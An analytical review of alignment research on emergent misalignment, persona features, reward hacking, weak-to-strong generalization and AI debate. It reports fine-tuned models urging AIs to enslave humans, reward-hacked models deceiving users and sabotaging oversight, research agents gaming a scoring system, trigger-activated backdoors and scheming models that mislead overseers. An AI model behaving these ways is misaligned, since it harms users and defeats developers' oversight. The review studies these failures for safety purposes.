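In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further. They used 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code containing a security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as they expected. But it also wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to someone who was fed up with their husband.

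To measure the effect, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions many times. A second model scored the answers, and coherent answers with low alignment scores counted as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. However, the researchers had selected those eight questions. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is the better guide to how far the misbehaviour spreads. Nadaf (2026) cites this figure alongside the better-known one in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

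Three comparisons help to explain the result. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause misalignment. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not turn malicious in ordinary conversation. The effect also largely disappeared when models were trained on the same insecure code but the user in the training data had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns from the intent an answer implies, which is probably malicious when the flaw is slipped into a stranger's program and helpful when a teacher asked for it.

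The effect does not depend on code. The team also trained models to continue lists of numbers, using answers from a model instructed to be evil. The training data left out those instructions but contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The resulting models also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question had the same format as the training data. Similarly, the insecure-code models misbehaved more when they had to answer as Python code.

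### How strong and how broad the effect is

One of *Nature*'s anonymous referees doubted that the finding was general, pointing out in the *Peer Review File* that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at a rate of about 3 per cent or less on the questions fixed in advance. An effect that is strong in GPT-4o and barely visible in open models could be a quirk of GPT-4o.

Betley and colleagues replied by reporting higher rates of misalignment in the newer GPT-4.1 and citing later work by others, who had built better model organisms. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and got high rates from small models that remained almost perfectly coherent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later induced the effect in four more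 open models.

| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | Subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice | 40–51% |
| Qwen3-32B | Subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice | 5–18% |
| Four open models tested by Vetter and colleagues | Subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice | 17–35% |
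| Open models from 14 billion parameters | Bad advice on medicine, finance or sport | Up to 40% |

The teams used different judges and settings, so small differences between rows mean little. The results still contradict the claim that the effect is confined to GPT-4o.

It answers less well a related objection, that the training and test tasks are too similar. Most of the high rates in open models come from training on bad advice, and many of the test questions ask for advice. Dangerous tips about kayaking are more like dangerous tips about money than flawed code is like praise for dictators. The best evidence that bad behaviour spreads between tasks as different as those last two still comes from OpenAI's models. I therefore think it is now well supported that bad behaviour spreads readily between topics, but not that it spreads just as readily between very different kinds of task.

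The same referee argued that the result was unsurprising. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, so training on a narrow dataset might simply switch refusal off. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal concerns harmful requests, whereas their model gave harmful answers to harmless ones. Their comparison with models trained to comply supports this reply. Those models refused much less often but were not broadly malicious, while the insecure-code models usually still refused.

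### The persona account

The most popular explanation for why training on flawed code can lead a model to recommend crimes begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Representing what sort of person is speaking helps the model predict what they will say next, so it learns to imitate many characters, some of them cruel or dishonest. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default.

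Fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model more likely to give such answers. The model could learn each mistake separately, but it can also shift towards characters who would give bad answers anyway, which improves its predictions across the whole dataset at once. Those characters have other unpleasant traits, which also appear in unrelated conversations. Costa and Vicente (2026) call this shift "assistant-persona reweighting" in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. The general theory behind it, called the persona selection model, is that training selects and refines one of the characters a model has already learned.

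In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for such characters inside GPT-4o.

1. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen.
2. They added each of 1,000 promising features to the original model's activations, to see which ones made it misbehave without making it incoherent.
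3. They subtracted the most effective features from the misaligned models, to see whether their behaviour improved.
4. They read the texts that activated the remaining ten features most strongly.

The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. The team named it the "toxic persona". Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The change in the toxic-persona feature separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones without error.

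Two further results fit this account. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. A score carries far less information than a written example, so the model could probably already represent the broad misbehaviour. The team also found references to playing a "bad boy" or other characters that were not ChatGPT in the written reasoning of some models it had rewarded for bad answers.

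The damage was also easy to repair. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code had misaligned GPT-4o, and further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1 per cent. Using correct health advice instead, which has nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and some kinds of misbehaviour in a wider set of tests did not return fully to normal. The health advice seems to have done more to stop the bad behaviour from spreading than to undo the training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues do not claim that light fine-tuning would cure every kind of misalignment.

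Other researchers have found the relevant directions without sparse autoencoders. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions that represent character traits. In their review of later work, Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting a persona vector during training or use changes the amount of emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found a misalignment direction with a similarly direct method.

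### Evidence for and against it in 2026

Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before any training on bad data. He had an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, process identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one dangerously reckless and the other careful. Because the answers were the same, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. Across four unrelated subjects, including code, these differences lay in much the same few directions, with an overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 expected by chance.

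He then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad data produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

This is strong evidence that the effect can work through something already in the model. It is weaker evidence for a usable remedy, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Nadaf acknowledges that he may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. Removing the directions after training instead reduced misalignment by only about a third. The experiment also can't show that the structure comes from pre-training, because he started with a model that had already been trained as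 an assistant.

One of his results doesn't fit well with the usual explanation based on intent. He repeated the comparison between plain insecure code and the same code for educational use, and did not find the original difference in the judged answers. The plain versions gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and the educational ones 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. In the first step of training, the plain code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the educational code did, but ordinary friendly chat pushed it harder than either. Misalignment from insecure code is weak in a model of this size, so I wouldn't discard the original comparison, which used a model with a much larger effect. But that comparison needs repeating in more models before other work relies much on it.

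Vetter and colleagues asked where persona features come from. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature for a harmful jailbreak character produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, against at most 35 per cent from fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated such features, and found many stories about villains, domination and manipulation.

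However, fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. Across the three models tested, the misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6 per cent, and in that case nearly a third of the answers were incoherent. When another model wrote question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents, fine-tuning on the pairs produced a rate of up to 10.4 per cent, and most answers stayed coherent. Pairs inspired by random documents produced a rate of about 4 per cent in the same model, so both the content and the form of the training data matter. One possible explanation is that a model learns to represent villains in pre-training, and fine-tuning on answers in the assistant's voice makes it associate the assistant with them. The million documents are a stand-in for real pre-training data, because the companies keep theirs secret. Nobody has yet removed such stories from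 pre-training to see whether the features still form.

Other work questions whether there is a single persona. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports fine-tuning one model on six harmful datasets. Three of the resulting models described themselves as aligned while giving harmful answers. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that different datasets lead to different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matches any one feature. A few partly independent traits that training can strengthen in different proportions would fit these results better than a single evil character that takes over the model.

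Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to play characters, damage they call persona-model collapse. They asked four families of models to answer a questionnaire about morality in the roles of 100 people. After the models were trained on insecure code, their answers moved to the extremes of the scale. In GPT-4o the share of extreme answers rose from 19 to 73 per cent. The models also gave less consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly in the same role.

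Training on secure code, the control, also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers, to 48 per cent. Across the four families it cut consistency by 60 per cent on average, compared with 75 per cent for insecure code. So most of the loss comes with fine-tuning of any kind, and only the rest is tied to harmful data. The two accounts are compatible, as Costa and Vicente say, but they have different consequences. If harmful training mainly selects the wrong character, selecting the right one should fix the model. If it also blurs the differences between characters, methods that work through personas will be less dependable on the models that need them.

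Overall, the 2026 evidence supports a modest version of the persona account, in which models contain directions associated with bad characters and these directions can cause broad misbehaviour. It gives much less support to the idea that a misaligned model has one coherent personality, so that one could predict the model's behaviour by imagining a person.

### Reward hacking and inoculation prompting

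Reward hacking is a more realistic danger than training on thousands of answers containing insecure code, which few developers would do knowingly. A model reward hacks when it earns high scores in training by cheating, for example by getting a program past its tests without solving the problem. Developers may reward this for a long time without noticing. If learning to cheat generalizes as learning to write insecure code does, ordinary training could produce a broadly misaligned model by accident.

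Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived users more, made up more facts and sabotaged oversight more often. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind used to train commercial models, and Costa and Vicente count it among the settings that have produced emergent misalignment. The disagreement may be partly about definitions. OpenAI's main test scored answers to 44 prompts for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal and unethical acts, so a model that quietly deceives its supervisors while it works could pass.

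Anthropic's setting matters more for research priorities than the insecure-code experiment. On Carlsmith's scale of realism, the insecure-code experiment belongs on the second level, because experimenters had to induce the behaviour. Misalignment that results from production training would come close to the third level, normal training, and would justify work on countermeasures as well as further study.

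One countermeasure is inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour or makes it unsurprising, and they leave it out after training. The reasoning comes from the educational version of the insecure-code experiment. If the prompt already explains why an answer is bad, the answer is weak evidence about the character of whoever wrote it, so training is less likely to change that character. The method is attractive for reward hacking because developers often can't find and remove every opportunity to cheat.

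Nadaf offers some early support. Adding such a framing reduced the push towards broad misalignment in the first step of training, and a scrambled text of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. But he did not train these models to the end, so the effect may not hold in a finished model. The bad behaviour may also survive training and reappear under certain prompts. In one of his experiments, a model that he had edited to remove the persona directions moved back towards misaligned answers under a prompt resembling an inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues, whom he cites, found a similar pattern when the prompts in training were the only defence. Tests of inoculation should therefore include the finished model with the training instruction put back.

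### What the finding should raise and lower

Research on generalization should get higher priority, mainly because emergent misalignment shows that the problem is real. Developers can only train models in a limited set of situations and have to hope that good behaviour carries over to the rest. Specialists failed to foresee what 6,000 examples of insecure code would do, so their expectations about other training data deserve less trust too. The work is also fairly easy, since Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, which university groups can afford to train repeatedly.

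Persona control deserves a smaller increase. It works in experiments, but its side effects can be severe. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning, which raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent, apparently because the training compensated for the steering. Developers who know that a model is misaligned also have little need to change its activations if only 120 good examples can repair it. Persona research is worth more where developers don't know that a model is misaligned, or can't reliably tell good examples from bad.

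Checking training data should also become a higher priority. With 6,000 examples in total, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment once 75 per cent of the code was insecure, or once only 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong. Earlier research on data poisoning changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions, so these figures are not safe limits. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on verifying data used near the end of training. The case for removing stories about villains from pre-training data is weaker for now, because Vetter and colleagues' documents did little harm by themselves.

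What should go down is confidence in narrow behavioural tests. A test of the trained task would only have shown that GPT-4o now wrote insecure code. General tests can fail too:

- Betley and colleagues made models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger, such as a certain word, appeared in the prompt. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing.
- In OpenAI's experiments the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.
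- In Weckauff and colleagues' models, the share of questions with a harmful answer rose in every case when they took the worst of ten answers instead of a single one.

The last point follows partly from arithmetic. If a model gives a misaligned answer 6 per cent of the time, a tester who collects eight independent answers has about a 61 per cent chance (0.94⁸) of seeing no misaligned ones.

These findings are a reason to test more widely, sample more answers, and conclude less from a clean result. They are also a reason to look inside the model, although OpenAI did this in an easy case, as its researchers acknowledge. They already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had prompts that reliably produced it. When they ranked the features using only the training data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise them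 as important.

### Who changed course

The finding attracted attention quickly. In their second reply to the referees, a little over seven months after the preprint, Betley and colleagues pointed to 72 citations and to follow-up research from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, whose team at DeepMind had just turned away from basic work on sparse autoencoders, co-wrote two of the follow-up papers. The citations and papers show that people took up the subject, but a laboratory can publish several papers on a topic without permanently reassigning anyone to it.

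OpenAI's researchers did report a change of mind, calling the project "a positive update for us" on the usefulness of sparse autoencoders. They said the technique had helped them progress faster than simpler methods, and they encouraged others to invest in similar approaches. About three months earlier, DeepMind had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI was looking for an unknown change, and DeepMind still thought sparse autoencoders were powerful for that kind of task. But OpenAI did not show that only a sparse autoencoder could have found the answer, and the direct methods of Chen, Soligo and their colleagues suggest that other methods could have found it too.

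The clearest change of agenda was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small organisation that tries to reduce the risk that powerful AI causes astronomical suffering. It used to concentrate on defining and measuring properties that could make an AI system more likely to cause such suffering, especially through conflict between agents. According to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, it has shifted its focus from evaluating these properties to "understanding and steering their emergence". It has also widened the traits it studies to include sadism, spite and a desire to punish, which could lead to suffering without any conflict.

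Staffing changed along with the terminology. In July, about five months after the preprint, *Summer Update 2025* (Taylor, 2025) listed personas as one of two new agendas, with three of four summer fellows assigned to it. This agenda built on the old one and still included better ways to measure models' preferences.

This case is weak evidence that organisations respond to findings from elsewhere, because some of the people involved helped to produce the finding. Niels Warncke, who is on the staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk, was a lead author of the original paper, and Daniel Tan, one of the three fellows, was another of its authors. They continued in the same direction after the result, whereas DeepMind's team changed direction after a surprising result about sparse autoencoders. The Center's *A Case for Model Persona Research* says that its interest in malicious personas motivated its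 work on emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting. The influence could have run in both directions.

Researchers also move for reasons unrelated to any finding. Mia Taylor, who had co-written follow-up papers on emergent misalignment, wrote the update as interim research director. In it she announced that she was leaving for another organisation, largely because her ethical views differed from the Center's.

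The Center on Long-Term Risk says it made this choice because nobody can experiment on the future systems it worries about, and it doubts that anything else researchers can study today is much more likely to carry over to them. It says it could be wrong if sufficiently heavy optimisation forces certain traits on any capable system, whatever character the system started with, or if advanced systems have personas too alien for human intuition to be useful. A reader raised the related worry that heavy reinforcement learning already makes current models less like simulators of arbitrary characters.

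The Center says that it may change its view as reinforcement learning becomes more important. This comes closer to a conditional priority than anything DeepMind wrote before testing its sparse autoencoders, but the Center does not specify what result would change its view or how much work it would then stop. If an experiment showed that persona features predict a model's behaviour in new situations much less well after long reinforcement learning than before it, the agenda would lose much of its justification.

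## Weak-to-strong generalization and debate: mixed evidence for scalable oversight

OpenAI could repair its misaligned models with about 120 good examples because its researchers could tell good examples from bad. Developers may lose that ability as models take on work that nobody on the staff can check, such as a million lines of complicated code. Scalable oversight research prepares for that situation. In debate, models argue before a weaker judge in order to improve its judgements. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model is trained on a weaker overseer's flawed judgements, in the hope that it will still learn the right thing from them. Experiments on both have had mixed results, and even a clear success would not settle which kind of work deserves more people.

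### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem by analogy. The team, at OpenAI, put a small language model in the place of the human supervisor and went through three steps for each task:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
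3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the best score it could reach.

Their main measure, performance gap recovered, is

(weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score).

Suppose the small supervisor model gets 60 per cent of answers right, the student gets 75 per cent, and the copy of the student trained on correct answers gets 90 per cent. The student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy.

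A student can outperform its supervisor because it doesn't have to learn the whole task from the labels. A model that can write complicated code has probably already learned to recognise whether code does what someone asked for. The labels then only need to indicate which task the student should do, and they may do that even if many of them are wrong. But the student may instead learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes.

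The measure requires correct answers, which nobody will have for the tasks that matter most. It also doesn't show the size of the gap. Recovering half of a 30-point gap is a gain of 15 points, while recovering half of a 2-point gap is a gain of one point, which could be noise.

### What OpenAI found in 2023

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

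On 22 standard language tasks, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even from very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In a simple change to the training, the researchers then rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

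Results on chess puzzles were less encouraging. Recovery could exceed 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and larger students recovered less from the same supervisor. Training in stages, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one, helped on chess puzzles but did little for language tasks.

The most relevant task for alignment is reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train the assistant. On the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and rarely more than 20 per cent. Further training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Recovery reached 30 to 40 per cent only when the researchers also used the correct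 answers to choose when to stop training, which a developer without those answers couldn't do. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" explains why its results might be too optimistic. The student models' pre-training data probably contained human answers to questions much like those in the tests, whereas a superhuman model may never have seen superhuman work. As a partial check, the team used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a stronger vision model that had been pre-trained without labels. The stronger model still did much better than AlexNet.

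Imitation is harder to dismiss as a problem. Large models today are surprisingly bad at copying a small model's mistakes, but future models will probably be very good at predicting human ones. To test how much this matters, the team added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, which made copying it trivial. Average recovery on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence method. The test is extreme, but it suggests that much of the success in 2023 depended on the students being bad at imitating their supervisors. In other tests, the team kept the number of wrong labels the same but changed which examples were wrong. Recovery differed greatly depending on the errors, so good recovery from a small model's mistakes is weak evidence about recovery from a person's.

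### Giving the problem to AI agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, that worked on this problem at Anthropic. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The task was to predict which chat answer people preferred, similar to the reward-modelling task that had gone badly at OpenAI. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. The agents recovered 0.97 after five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000.

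That comparison makes the agents look better than it should. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they were partly choosing methods by their test results.

Some of the agents cheated. One method was to change a single prediction, submit again and infer the correct answer from whether the score rose. On a set of maths problems, agents exploited the fact that the most common answer was often right, and on coding problems they ran the programs. Neither shortcut needed the supervisor's labels or the student's knowledge. Wen and colleagues say they had not predicted any of these hacks.

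They therefore tried two of the agents' ideas, unchanged, on maths and coding. The best one worked on both, and the other worked only on maths. They also applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where performance improved by half a point, which is within the range of noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's preferences properly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. They may be right, but until someone shows this, the 0.97 is evidence about two small models, one only eight times the size of the other.

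The experiment does change what people should do in this area. If agents can raise the score for $22 an hour, it makes sense to buy more computing time and to move people to designing tests that agents can't game. Wen and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. Human direction still helped somewhat. Agents given different broad directions at the start improved faster and finished with higher scores than agents given none, which soon converged on a few ideas. But specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance made performance much worse.

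### Substitute or complement

If weak-to-strong training eventually worked well on every task, one could argue that fewer researchers should work on debate and other ways of improving labels, because labels from unaided people are good enough. But one could also argue for putting more researchers on that work, because the same training would get even better results from better labels.

Jan Leike, who co-wrote both the OpenAI paper and the Anthropic one, discussed how the two approaches fit together in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, published soon after the OpenAI paper. He thought either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but he expected to combine them. For example, people could judge some debates, and a strong model could learn from those verdicts how to judge new ones. He wanted to align models up to about four orders of magnitude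 of training compute beyond human level. He roughly estimated that ordinary weak-to-strong training might cover one of these, the fact that judging work is easier than producing it another one or two, and scalable oversight the rest.

Ansh Radhakrishnan, in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, argues that researchers should treat the two as a single line of research and compare every new method with the best of both kinds. Wen and colleagues partly did so. One of their four hand-tuned methods trained the student to write critiques to help its supervisor, a form of scalable oversight, and it did no better than 0.23 on the chat task. But this only tests the approaches against each other, so it can't show whether combining them would bring more benefit than using either alone.

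Researchers would have to vary the labels and the training separately to find that out. The scores below are invented, with a ceiling of 90 per cent.

| Source of labels | Training | Score if they are substitutes | Score if they are complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | Ordinary | 65 | 65 |
| Supervisor alone | Weak-to-strong method | 88 | 70 |
| Supervisor helped by debate | Ordinary | 80 | 80 |
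| Supervisor helped by debate | Weak-to-strong method | 89 | 89 |

With ordinary training, debate adds 15 points in both cases. With the weak-to-strong method, it adds 1 point if the two methods are substitutes and 19 if they are complements. Someone who saw only the first and third rows could not tell whether to keep funding debate research once a good weak-to-strong method existed.

Better training can probably replace better labels on tasks where the student has already learned the answers, but much less so on other tasks. Several of the agents' best methods rely heavily on what the student has already learned. One looks for a direction in the student's activations that separates true from false, and gives more weight to labels that agree with it. Another method, which relied on the student's untrained guesses, failed on coding, where those guesses were poor. *The Capabilities and Limitations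 of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect better training and better labels to complement each other. In its analysis, the student is limited mainly by how well the supervisor generalizes, by how closely the supervisor's confidence matches its accuracy, and by training too long on the supervisor's labels.

A scheming model would make the two approaches much less interchangeable. On questions nobody can check, developers would have to take what Leike calls a "leap of faith on generalization". A capable model could do well on everything developers can check, then deceive them on the questions it recognises as uncheckable. OpenAI's plan assumed that a model trained only to predict text has no long-term goals and so would not scheme. Hubinger gives a low chance that such training produces a misaligned agent, which supports this assumption, but his estimate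 doesn't cover models after reinforcement learning.

Ansh Radhakrishnan would test each method twice, first on an ordinary model with held-out answers and then on a model that a hostile team has prepared to undermine the method. He doesn't see how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on models that scheme. A comment under his post predicts that no weak-to-strong method will do well in the second test, but that some oversight methods will. If that is correct, even a weak-to-strong method that recovered a strong model's full performance would justify cutting oversight research only for models that developers already have reason to trust.

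*Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* suggests that the 2023 work can also be read as a model of the oversight problem in which people can develop solutions. Burns and colleagues say others can use their set-up to compare oversight methods. On this reading, their main contribution was to make the problem easier to study, which raises the priority of any oversight research that can use the set-up, including debate.

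### What the judge can see

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They hoped that a judge who couldn't find the answer alone could still tell which side had the better argument. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

Debate has worked best when the judge lacks the evidence. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges answered questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Debate beat consultancy because the debaters brought out the relevant parts of the passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of it comes from the debaters finding evidence rather than the judge evaluating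 it better.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and tasks with images. In these tasks, the judge is at a disadvantage mainly because it is a weaker model. Elasky and colleagues describe the effects of debate as weak or absent in the tests where the judge could see everything.

The tests with hidden evidence are relevant because they resemble real oversight. Someone overseeing a model that has written a million lines of code can't read them all, and is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the passage. Debate may help the overseer find the lines that matter but give little help in judging those lines.

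The choice of baseline also affects the results. In many of these experiments, researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that debate's accuracy advantage over consultancy appeared under that condition. A consultant who must defend a wrong answer is little help, so beating one is weaker evidence for debate than beating a consultant who can argue for the answer it prefers.

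### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues used that fairer form of consultancy. In their version of debate, one copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees and argues for its own view. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judges whether the solution is correct. Consultancy has no critic, and the proposer defends the solution it actually produced.

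The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A computer can check the answers to both. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions and so penalises a judge that approves everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution itself.

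| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
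| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate improved the verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and had no effect in the other two. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. Approving fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement for training, because rewarding a model for wrong answers reinforces flawed reasoning.

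More computation doesn't seem to explain debate's gains, at least in programming. Giving the judge a second independent consultant added more argument but no independent check, and the verdicts were still worse than those from debate.

In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic had essentially no advantage over the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion as evidence instead of checking it.

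Every strong model in the study was better at judging solutions than at producing them, even in the two failures, so those failures can't be explained by judging being as hard as producing. The models' success rates were 60 to 74 per cent when working alone and 76 to 91 per cent when acting as verifiers. Leike's calculations assumed that judging is easier than producing, but these results suggest that this difference doesn't help a weaker judge unless the critic is better at judging than the judge is.

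Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. Both conditions held in every success and neither held in the two failures, so the results don't show which matters more. Both also correlated with general capability. A better experiment would vary the conditions separately, for example by giving a strong critic to a judge that doesn't check, then training or prompting that judge to check and rerunning the same problems.

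The role of the judge needs a harder test too. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic, so a developer could do about as well by using the critic's verdict directly. A judge is useful because the critic may be untrustworthy, but this critic was giving its own opinion and had no reason to mislead. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can use help from a stronger model, but not that it could resist a stronger model that was trying to deceive it. Older experiments in which researchers assigned a debater the wrong side are more informative about resistance to deception, although their version of consultancy was unfair.

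Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and the critic's first statement, and found no significant change in any successful pairing. The judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Further rounds didn't help in the unsuccessful pairings either. These findings apply only to judging finished answers. Rebuttals might still be useful for training the debaters, which the researchers did not test.

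### Larger gaps and harder arguments

All five judges were weaker than the debaters, but future overseers may face much larger gaps in capability. *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured capability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, in four games between an overseer and a stronger system. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in ratings. Success rates fell in every game as the system grew stronger.

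This is a problem for staged plans, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps make each stage safer but require more stages. For example, if each of four independent stages succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all four succeed only 66 per cent of the time. Debate's lead over the other games is therefore a reason to prefer it, but a much weaker reason to rely on it for a long chain.

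Theorists have worried about a different failure, called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest model can split the argument for a false claim into a hundred plausible steps, one of which contains a mistake that neither side can find. The honest critic knows that something is wrong but can't point to it, and a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had earlier shown that, in theory, an honest debater could win with modest computation against an opponent with far more, but their result did not solve this problem.

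They proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to address it. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim instead of having to find the mistake. The prover then has to challenge those probabilities, and the process repeats on still smaller claims. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent. One assumption is stability, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Whether real arguments about code or research plans are stable in this sense is an empirical question that Elasky and colleagues' simpler protocol doesn't test.

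Zhang and colleagues address another source of error, the mistakes human judges make even when they know what to check. Each further check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a person handles each check correctly 95 per cent of the time and rejects the claim whenever a check fails, a true claim survives ten checks only about 60 per cent of the time. Dividing an argument into smaller checks can still be worthwhile if it makes each check much easier. In simulations with language models in both roles, answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. No people took part, so the simulations are weak evidence of how reliably a human would check.

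### What should change, and who has acted

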